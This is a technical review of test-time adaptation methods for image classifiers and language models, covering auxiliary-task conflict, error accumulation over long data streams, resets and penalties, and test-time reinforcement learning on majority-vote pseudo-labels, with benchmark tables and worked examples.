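However, averages can hide conflict on individual steps. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) fine-tuned a video generator with ordinary training, not test-time adaptation. The auxiliary gradient opposed the main one in 41% to 58% of the last 100 steps, depending on the random seed, yet the average cosine between them (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) was within 0.004 of zero.

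### Ambiguous and misleading orientations

Sun and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on video frames from seven classes. Episodic adaptation raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but left it at 70.2% on airplanes. They found that it was often impossible to tell whether a plane pictured in the sky had been rotated.

Most of the pictures also had black margins on two sides. A quarter turn moves these margins from the sides to the top and bottom, so a network can rule out two of the four angles without using any features of the plane. That alone can cut the rotation loss from log 4 (1.39) to log 2 (0.69). Accuracy on cars didn't change either, even though cars have an obvious right way up, so ambiguous orientation may not be the only reason accuracy didn't improve.

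Adaptation did not help on the airplanes, but it can reduce accuracy when orientation is linked to the class. Suppose a model distinguishes sixes from nines, and its auxiliary task is to tell whether a digit is upright or upside down. An upside-down nine looks like a six, and vice versa. If 73% of the training digits are sixes, a six shape is upright 73% of the time and a nine shape only 27% of the time, and the auxiliary head learns these odds.

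Let the extractor output a for a six shape and −a for a nine shape, with a = 1 after training. The main head uses this output as the logit for "six", and the auxiliary head uses it as the logit for "upright". When an upright nine arrives, the main head classifies it correctly with 73% confidence. The method then trains on the original, with the label "upright", and on a rotated copy, with the label "upside down". The auxiliary head gives each correct label a probability of only 27%, and gradient descent corrects this by reducing a. With a step size of 1:

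| Steps | a | Auxiliary loss | Probability of "nine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

After two steps, the model mistakes the nine for a six, even though every auxiliary label was correct. The auxiliary gradient conflicts with the main-task gradient for nines, the rare class, but agrees with it for sixes, the common class. If the image had been a six, the same procedure would have increased a and made the correct prediction more certain.

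### Overfitting to the auxiliary task

In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when adaptation fits the auxiliary task too closely. They used the two-moons problem, in which the points form two interlocking crescents. The main task was to identify which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to identify which side of a straight line it was on. A small network learned both with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then moved and rotated the points to create 150 test set-ups.

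Ordinary test-time training worked well when the shift was mild but quickly got worse as the shift grew. In one severe case, it moved the decision boundary further from its correct position. The extractor had found features that worked for the auxiliary head but did not resemble those the main head was trained on.

The paper also derives the accuracy after complete overfitting, when the features contain no more information about the class than the auxiliary label does:

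accuracy = Σ P(s) × Σ P(c | s)², summed over auxiliary labels s and classes c

With two classes, if each auxiliary label occurs with one class 90% of the time, accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. At 70%, it falls to 58%. A randomly chosen rotation angle is independent of the class, so with ten equally common classes the formula gives 10%, the same as guessing. The result assumes that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training, label frequencies haven't changed, and test and training features have the same distribution. In practice, adaptation usually stops long before it overfits this badly.

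TTT++ makes two main changes. It replaces rotation prediction with a contrastive task, in which the network learns to give similar features to two altered views of the same image and different features to other images. It also stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features and adds a penalty when the test features drift away from them:

‖μ(train) − μ(test)‖² + ‖Σ(train) − Σ(test)‖²

The method applies this penalty to the outputs of both the extractor and the auxiliary head. When batches are small, it estimates the test statistics from a queue of recent batches. In the severe two-moons case, TTT++ raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

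These are the error rates on images with a ResNet-50:

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 29.1% | 61.2% | 12.1% |
| Tent | 12.6% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 14.3% | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Contrastive task alone | 10.7% | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| Feature penalty alone | 11.9% | 35.8% | 12.1% |
| TTT++ | 9.8% | 34.1% | 9.5% |

Rotation prediction beat the unadapted model on all three datasets, so the paper's clearest evidence of harm comes from the two-moons problem. On VisDA-C, where models train on synthetic images and then classify real ones, the contrastive task cut the average error over 12 classes from 58.7% to 25.7% but raised the error on cars from 30.6% to 37.0%. With the feature penalty, the error on cars was 31.7%. The paper compares every method with a single unadapted model, so some of these differences may come from joint training.

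### Losses on Office-Home

Zhao and colleagues found that adapting with rotation prediction can reduce accuracy on real images. On Office-Home, the source model's error rose from 39.2% to 40.2% with episodic adaptation and to 42.2% with online adaptation. On CIFAR-10.1, error fell from 12.8% to 12.5% with episodic adaptation but rose to 13.5% with online adaptation. A change of visual style doesn't always cause the problem. On PACS, error fell from 39.5% to 25.3% with episodic adaptation and to 26.6% with online adaptation.

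The one-point episodic loss on Office-Home may have occurred because the jointly trained network was less accurate than the baseline before it adapted, rather than because of the updates. The benchmark's oracle can keep the unadapted version for any batch. If the oracle selects by accuracy, a model that resets after every batch can't do worse than its own starting point.

If both versions start from the same network, joint training can't explain the further two points lost online. Updates that suited one batch may have harmed later ones. Zhao and colleagues don't identify the cause of the problem on Office-Home. One possible cause is that many of its objects, such as pens and scissors, have no natural upright position.

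### Reducing the conflict

In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent conflict by training two separate encoders, one on the labels and one on a contrastive task. They then froze the first and trained the second to match its features. At test time, the contrastive loss updates the second encoder, which supplies features to the frozen classifier.

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the average distance between each model's features and those its classifier had learned from was compared before and after 20 rounds of adaptation. It grew from 83.0 to 107.5 for a Y-shaped network and fell slightly, from 192.1 to 190.4, for CTA. CTA's features started further away, so the direction of change is more informative than the distances themselves.

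CTA reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and was more accurate on all 15 corruptions. About six points of that gain came from training, because CTA's model was already 71.7% accurate before it adapted. Four earlier auxiliary-task methods, including TTT++, raised average accuracy by at least 14 points, but all four were less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on defocus blur and zoom blur.

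Another approach is to correct the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts with the main one. In the two-parameter example with a main target of 1, removing the conflicting part changes g(aux) from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5). The inner product of the two gradients is then zero, and a step improves the auxiliary prediction without changing the main one. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) used a similar correction, which reduced the rate of conflict almost to zero and increased computing time by about 11%. But it calculated the main gradient from labelled examples, which test-time adaptation does not have.

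Updates to a language model can be checked directly, because any real text shows which word comes next. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studied models that keep learning from text they have generated. After a series of such updates, one more lowered a small model's loss on the text it had just learned from by 0.035, but raised its loss on the next human-written passage by 0.038. The paper's safeguard tests each update on separate real text before keeping it. An image classifier can't do the same with new photographs, because they come without class labels.

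*Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for adapting models that answer questions about images, without the need for joint training. The model receives the original image and a copy rotated by up to 45 degrees, and learns to output the direction and angle of the rotation as text, so it needs no extra head. Because it can compare the two images, it can often work out the angle even if the object has no obvious upright position. The method takes eight gradient steps before the model answers the question about the original image, then resets the model to the source weights for the next question.

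Accuracy improved for all four models on all five benchmarks, though usually by less than one percentage point. The largest gain was 2.0 points, on a benchmark with only 218 questions. The paper argues that known angles make the training signal reliable, but the example of the six and the nine shows that a correct auxiliary label doesn't guarantee a better answer to the main question.

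## Error accumulation over long streams

Online adaptation keeps every update, so learning from a wrong predicted label makes similar mistakes more likely later in the stream. Learning from correct labels also makes similar correct predictions more likely, so a model can improve for a long time before accumulated errors reduce its accuracy.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, distinguish two problems. Error accumulation is the growth of mistakes as a model trains on its own wrong predictions, and it can end with the model predicting only a few classes. Forgetting is the loss of what the model learned from labelled source data. For example, a classifier could adapt to a month of fog without training on any wrong predictions and still be worse at classifying clear pictures when the fog lifts.

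### How small errors grow

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed error accumulation with a very simple model. Each input is one number, drawn from a bell curve around μ₀ for class 0 or μ₁ for class 1. The model stores an estimated mean for each class, labels each batch, and moves each stored mean slightly towards the inputs it has just given that label. Suppose it makes only one kind of mistake, and a share ε of the inputs it labels 0 really belong to class 1. If class 0 has a true share of p₀:

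average of inputs labelled 0 = (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁

share of inputs labelled 0 = p₀/(1 − ε)

When the classes are equally common, the model assigns label 0 to 56% of inputs if ε is 10%, 71% if ε is 30%, and 100% if ε is 50%.

Suppose two classes have true means of 0 and 2, and the stored mean for class 0 has drifted to 0.4. It drifts further only if more than 20% of the inputs labelled 0 belong to the other class, because otherwise those inputs average 0.4 or less. A constant error rate therefore shifts the model by a limited amount. Collapse requires the error rate to keep rising, which can happen because a shifted mean causes more mislabelling.

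Hoang and colleagues simulated error accumulation with 6,000 inputs in batches of ten. When they flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step, the two clusters merged. The model stayed accurate without the flips. Because they imposed the errors, the simulation shows how errors spread but doesn't measure how often they arise.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall when the data don't change. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a linear classifier and two clouds of points, one per class. The clouds were rotated by 20 degrees, and noise was added mostly at right angles to the line between the classes. Tent could adjust only the two scales of a batch normalisation layer, and adjusting them changes the direction of the decision boundary. Tent took 60,000 steps on the same 300,000 points.

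With moderate noise, Tent reached a boundary that separated the classes well and stayed there. With stronger noise, it moved past the accurate boundaries and ended at one with low entropy and low accuracy. A linear classifier is most certain about points far from its boundary. Strong noise spreads the points widely, so a boundary that cuts across the noise is far from most points and gives low entropy, even though the noise is unrelated to the class.

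The scales also kept growing in this example. Press and colleagues found similar growth in a ResNet-50, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Tests long enough to show the decline

Earlier papers often joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images, called CIN-C. Some methods were still losing accuracy when the stream ended, and others had not yet started to. The source model's accuracy also varies greatly between corruptions, which makes a gradual decline hard to see.

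Press and colleagues built a longer benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two corruptions, and one fades as the other strengthens, as when fog turns to rain. The researchers measured a source ResNet-50 on every combination of corruptions and severities, using more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose sequences of corruptions that kept the model's accuracy nearly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2% for the three difficulty levels. Each level has nine runs of 7.5 million images, which combine three speeds of change with three orderings of the corruptions.

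These are average accuracies for the ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without its penalty for moving away from the source parameters, and RDumb is ETA with regular resets.

| | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
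| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA's accuracy showed no sign of decline on CIN-C but fell almost to random guessing on CCC-Medium. Recomputing only the batch statistics kept accuracy above the source model's throughout, as expected of a method that carries nothing from one batch to the next. EATA was the only earlier method with gradient updates that also beat the source model at every level. On a vision transformer, however, it was more accurate than the source model on CIN-C (44.4% versus 40.1%) but less accurate on CCC-Medium (38.5% versus 42.0%).

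Returning to familiar conditions doesn't prevent the decline. Hoang and colleagues had in mind a surveillance camera that goes through the same changes of light every day. They ran methods through the same 15 corruptions 20 times, with unbalanced classes in each batch. The ImageNet-C version had 75,000 images per visit, or 1.5 million in total. The table shows error rates, so lower is better:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
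|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| TRIBE | 63.6% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

A test that stopped after one visit would have ranked EATA first. TRIBE failed even though it keeps a copy of the source model to steady its updates. ROID was stable, but on CIFAR-10-C its error stayed close to 73% from the first visit, well above the source model's 43.5%.

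RoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 24.6% to 70.3% over 3 million images, and exceeded the source model's error on the seventh pass through the data. By the end, it labelled almost every animal "deer" and labelled vehicles "airplane". It was most likely to merge classes that had similar features in the source model.

### Periodic and triggered resets

RDumb restores the source parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Press and colleagues chose the interval using four corruptions kept out of the main tests. On those four, any interval from 500 to 2,000 steps gave an accuracy between 46.0% and 46.7%. Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA's accuracy peaked after only about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

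RDumb matched or beat the more elaborate methods overall. Across nine networks, it was more accurate than EATA on seven, by an average of 4.5 points, and 0.25 points less accurate on the other two. But a model can still lose accuracy between resets. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer was 9.3% accurate without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

Each reset also discards useful adaptation, so accuracy drops until the model has adapted again. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, try to reduce this loss with adaptive and selective reset (ASR):

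1. Average the logits over each batch, convert them to probabilities, and measure how concentrated these are on a few classes.
2. Reset if the concentration exceeds its own running average.
3. Restore only the layers nearest the output, and more of them the larger the excess. Earlier work had found that damage from wrong labels begins there.
4. Between resets, pull important parameters towards values accumulated earlier in the stream, to recover useful adaptation.

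They added ASR and periodic resets to ROID and ran both on CCC, again with 7.5 million images per run:

| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The timing of resets and the choice of layers to reset both mattered. In a smaller comparison, ASR averaged 38.3%. The average fell to 35.9% when resets came at a fixed interval of 20,000 steps, and to 35.4% when every reset covered the whole network.

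ASR adds at least five settings. Lim and colleagues chose them using part of a held-out CCC-Hard stream, and CCC-Hard was the difficulty level on which ASR then gained most. The reset trigger can also fire when a batch really does contain few classes. In one test, however, a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy despite causing more unnecessary resets.

### Penalties for leaving the source parameters

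EATA tries to prevent forgetting without resets, by adding a penalty to its filtered entropy loss:

λ × Σ F(i) × (θ(i) − θ(i, source))², summed over the adapted parameters i

F(i) estimates how much the model's predictions depend on parameter i, so the penalty restrains important parameters more strongly. The penalty also slows useful adaptation, which may explain why ETA beat EATA by two points on CIN-C. EATA's published code estimates F from 2,000 clean ImageNet images, which a user may not have. Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead.

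The penalty strength λ that works best on a short stream can be a poor choice for a long one. Setting λ to 100 gave higher accuracy than the default of 2,000 on the held-out corruptions (47.1% versus 44.0%), but lower accuracy on the long CCC-Hard stream (3.8% versus 8.7%). A stronger penalty can also reduce accuracy on a long stream. Raising λ from 2,000 to 4,000 on the vision transformer lowered its accuracy on CCC-Medium from 38.5% to 16.5%.

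PeTTA, the method of Hoang and colleagues, adjusts the penalty as the model changes. It measures how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from the source averages. As this distance grows, PeTTA strengthens the penalty and slows the model's updates. Another loss term keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the source model's. On the recurring ImageNet-C stream, a fixed penalty reduced the average error only from 93.4% to 92.9%, while the full method reduced it to 60.5%.

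PeTTA needs feature statistics from source data. It outperformed periodic resets, but the main comparison put resets at a disadvantage by resetting the model every 1,000 images instead of every 1,000 steps. Resetting every 75,000 images, close to RDumb's original interval, gave an average error of 67.6%, still higher than PeTTA's.

Hoang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 36% for PeTTA over 5.1 million CCC images, compared with 17% for the source model. Later tests on CCC-Medium found lower accuracy. Lim and colleagues measured 22.6%, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, below the source model's 16.8%. Differences in settings or implementation may explain the gap, but users would also have to choose these.

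### Averaged and frozen teachers

CoTTA, the method of Wang and colleagues, addresses error accumulation with a teacher and forgetting with random restoration:

1. Start with two copies of the source model, a teacher and a student.
2. Take the teacher's prediction as the pseudo-label. If the source model's confidence in an image is low, average the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of it.
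3. Train the student to match the pseudo-label.
4. Move the teacher slightly towards the student: new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student.
5. Restore a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their source values.

Averaging smooths out individual bad updates, but it also shrinks the source parameters' direct share of the teacher to 0.999ⁿ after n steps, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, which learned from earlier versions of the teacher.

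Sójka and colleagues tested whether this only postpones the decline. They compared an averaged teacher with one frozen at its source weights, using CoTTA's training loss but not its restoration. The frozen teacher could still update its batch statistics. These are the students' accuracies:

| | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC, 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
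| Averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

The averaged teacher improved results on the usual short test but worsened them on both long streams. The frozen teacher prevented this, but using new batch statistics alone reached 31.4% and 27.3% on the long streams, so the gradient updates made with the frozen teacher seem to have added nothing.

Freezing the teacher helped more in some complete methods. In AdaContrast, which also trains on a contrastive task, freezing the teacher raised accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream from 18.8% to 40.4%. Across four teacher-based methods, five long streams and two batch sizes, the original versions scored at least one percentage point of accuracy below the source model in 21 of 40 cases. The versions with a frozen teacher did so in three cases, all with batches of ten images.

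The negative flip rate measures the build-up of errors more directly because it counts only new mistakes. It rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers but stayed flat with frozen ones. However, models with frozen teachers adapt more slowly. Over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, freezing CoTTA's teacher lowered its average accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes restoring randomly chosen weights to their original values as a way to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Sójka and colleagues found that the benefit depended heavily on the restoration rate. Over 20 repetitions, restoring 10% of the weights per step instead of 0.1% raised CoTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 73.1% but lowered it on ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 29.0%. Without restoration, ImageNet-C accuracy was 53.5%.

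Results can conflict even for the same method and dataset. Press and colleagues found Tent stable over 100 million CIFAR-10-C images, but Sójka and colleagues measured its average accuracy at 20.1% over 3 million, compared with 56.5% for the source model. Tent's stability over 256 batches in the earlier severity tests is much weaker evidence that it stays stable over long streams.

A slower teacher can also seem safe on a short stream but fail on a longer one. When Sójka and colleagues raised the teacher's averaging factor from 0.999 to 0.9999, CoTTA was more accurate over 20 repetitions than the version with a frozen teacher, but much less accurate over 100.

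## Language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same hard question repeatedly, because it picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. Its most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses that answer as a pseudo-label and trains the model to give it more often. This makes the model more consistent whether or not the label is right.

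### How TTRL works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method for questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sample 64 solutions from the current model and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions for training. Give a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.
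4. Update the model so that rewarded solutions become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Return to the question later with the updated model and vote again.

The update uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six of ten solutions give the answer 12 and four give 15. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so solutions with 12 get a weight of +0.82 and those with 15 get −1.22. If all ten agree, every weight is zero and the question no longer changes the model. If that unanimous answer is wrong, the model can then correct it only through what it learns from other questions.

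Zuo and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same questions, without using the correct answers in training. The table shows accuracy before and after TTRL on three sets of maths questions and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
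| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The 7B model lost 1.4 points on GPQA, the only loss in the table. The final models also did better than a majority vote by the source model. On AMC, the 1.5B model's final average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial majority answers. This is possible because the model votes again after each update, and learning from one question can improve its answers to others.

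Part of the gain may come from learning to finish and present an answer. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the 1.5B model's average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the source model may often have run out of space. In later tests, a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before adaptation, and TTRL raised this only to 77.9%. Those tests used different sampling settings, but they suggest that ordinary instruction training can supply much of the gain seen in the first model.

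Zuo and colleagues also asked why TTRL works when the label, which is the model's majority answer, is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the label was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the label was wrong, the model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match it, so they rightly received no reward.

TTRL can make mostly correct reward decisions and still reward only wrong answers. Suppose that ten of 64 solutions share one wrong answer, six give the right answer, and the other 48 give various wrong answers. TTRL rewards the ten because theirs is the most common answer. It correctly withholds a reward from the 48, so 75% of its reward decisions are correct, but every solution it rewards is wrong.

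One of the two causes of failure the paper names is unsuitable training settings, especially the number of passes through the data and the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. In the failed runs on AIME 2024, the model's entropy stayed high instead of falling.

The second is too little prior knowledge of the subject. To test this, Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train the 1.5B model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. The gain shrank from 45.4 points at the easiest level to 16.8 at the hardest, so TTRL still improved accuracy on average even on the hardest questions.

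### How a majority becomes unanimous

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of repeated updates. In their analysis, each update maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pre-update model. The regularisation strength β sets the size of the penalty.

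At the optimum, the update multiplies the probability of every solution that gives the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the majority answer has a share p, this gives:

new p = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, with β = 1. If each update reaches its optimum, the shares change as follows:

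| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 3.2% |

If the more common answer were the right one, the same numbers would mean an improvement. The unlabelled evidence would be the same in both cases, as in the earlier two-worlds example.

In practice, each update covers only part of the distance to its optimum, so the change takes longer. The penalty in the formula limits each step but not the total distance, because it measures how far the new model is from the previous one. If it measured the distance from the source model instead, the wrong answer's share would level off at 80.3%.

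He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% at a geometric rate. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update increases its share.

The second assumption seems too weak for the conclusion. A share that rose from 60% to 65%, then 67.5%, then 68.75%, would keep growing but never pass 70%. For the share to reach 100%, each update must also cover a reasonable part of the distance to its optimum. The stated rate, at which the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, seems to require each update to reach its optimum.

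The first assumption can also fail, because the label comes from a limited number of samples and can change by chance when two answers are almost equally common.

### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately analyses two reasons a majority label can be wrong. The answer the model is most likely to give may be wrong, in which case even an unlimited number of samples would produce the wrong label. Or that answer may be right, but the samples may happen to contain more copies of another answer.

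With two possible answers, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong label:

| Number of samples | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

More samples make an unlucky vote less likely, but they also make a wrong label more certain when the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that, with m samples and a probability ρ of a right answer, the sampled majority differs from the model's true majority with a probability of at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). With many samples, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model is wrong more often than right. (With more than two possible answers, a right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered.)

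In experiments on AMC, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 made the labels and the model's accuracy more stable. But no number of samples can correct a model that usually gives the wrong answer. On AIME 2025, nearly all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's labels were wrong from the start. As it trained on them, its agreement with itself rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

They also tested four methods on all 30 combinations of five models and six question sets. RENT rewards low entropy instead of agreement. Co-Reward also takes votes on a reworded version of each question. PC-Dr.DPO, their own method, trains on pairs of solutions and makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. They measured accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, so the results include any late decline.

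| Method | Less accurate than the source model | Collapsed during training | Total harmed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Co-Reward | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| RENT | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 1 | 2 | 3 |

TTRL did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B or the maths-specialised 1.5B model on any of the six sets. Its largest measured loss was on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, where the general 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. PC-Dr.DPO, which uses a wide voting margin as a sign that a label is stable, raised the same model's accuracy to 45.3%. Close votes may therefore have contributed to TTRL's loss, though the two methods differ in other ways too. PC-Dr.DPO can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

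### Losses on individual questions

A model's average accuracy can rise even as it starts to fail questions it used to answer correctly. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared the share of right answers to each question at the first three checkpoints of TTRL with the share at the last five. Across three models and two sets of questions, 21.6% of questions counted as degraded and only 0.7% as learned. The models answered another 44.5% mostly correctly throughout.

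The models differed greatly on MATH-500:

| Model | Source accuracy | Accuracy after TTRL | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The definitions make losses much easier to record than gains. A question counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, so an improvement from 20% to 90% doesn't count. A fall from 75% to 50%, however, counts as degradation.

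The comparison also starts early in training, not quite at the source model. Lin and colleagues classed Qwen3-4B as reliably right from the start on 74.4% of questions, though the source model's accuracy was only 52.9%. The model may have made much of its gain before or during the first checkpoints, where this comparison would miss it. A degraded question has lost accuracy since early in training, but the adapted model may still do no worse on it than the source model did.

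Llama's results are also hard to reconcile. Its accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the questions where it got worse, and on a further 36.4% of questions its answers were wrong at the beginning and mostly wrong at the end. If those figures described the same answers as the overall average, final accuracy could be at most about 45%, not 52.1%. The overall average may come from a different checkpoint or different sampling settings. The study is good evidence that averages hide losses, but weaker evidence that TTRL damaged half of Llama's answers.

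Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as an early sign of trouble. It is the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For a single question, the flip rate is the share of recent steps at which its majority answer changed, so two changes in the last five steps give a flip rate of 40%.

The flip rate is high early in training, while several answers compete for the majority. It drops as one answer takes over, before accuracy visibly falls. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it dropped. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window" because the right answer can still win the vote.

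The flip rate falls whether a model settles on the right answer, as Qwen3-4B usually did, or on a wrong one. It is therefore more useful as a sign that the labels are about to become fixed than as a measure of harm.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate in three ways. It reduces the reward while a question's label keeps changing, and gives a small reward to any other answer that receives at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested label appears to have settled, it skips most further updates on that question. On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut Llama's share of degraded questions from 53.8% to 24.0%. Average accuracy across four sets of questions was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with TTRL, depending on the model.

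### Rewards for confidence

A language model can also learn from its own confidence instead of a majority vote. This is closer to entropy minimisation in image classifiers, but a solution contains hundreds of predictions, one for each token, and there are several ways to combine them. A study by He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, using about 17,000 maths questions and tuning the settings for each reward separately.

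| Reward | What increases it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token predictions that are far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the tokens | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

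Multiplying probabilities favours short answers because every extra token makes the product smaller. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for 100. The model can therefore increase its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

Averaging entropy over tokens removes this penalty on length, but it lets the model lower its average by adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 100 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01, the average falls to 0.255, though the solution is no better. Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer, and accuracy declined more slowly with it.

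At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then the share of solutions that agreed with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples, but accuracy eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

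In another experiment, the model was trained on 25 questions one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. For 22 questions, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely, whether it was right or wrong. For the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

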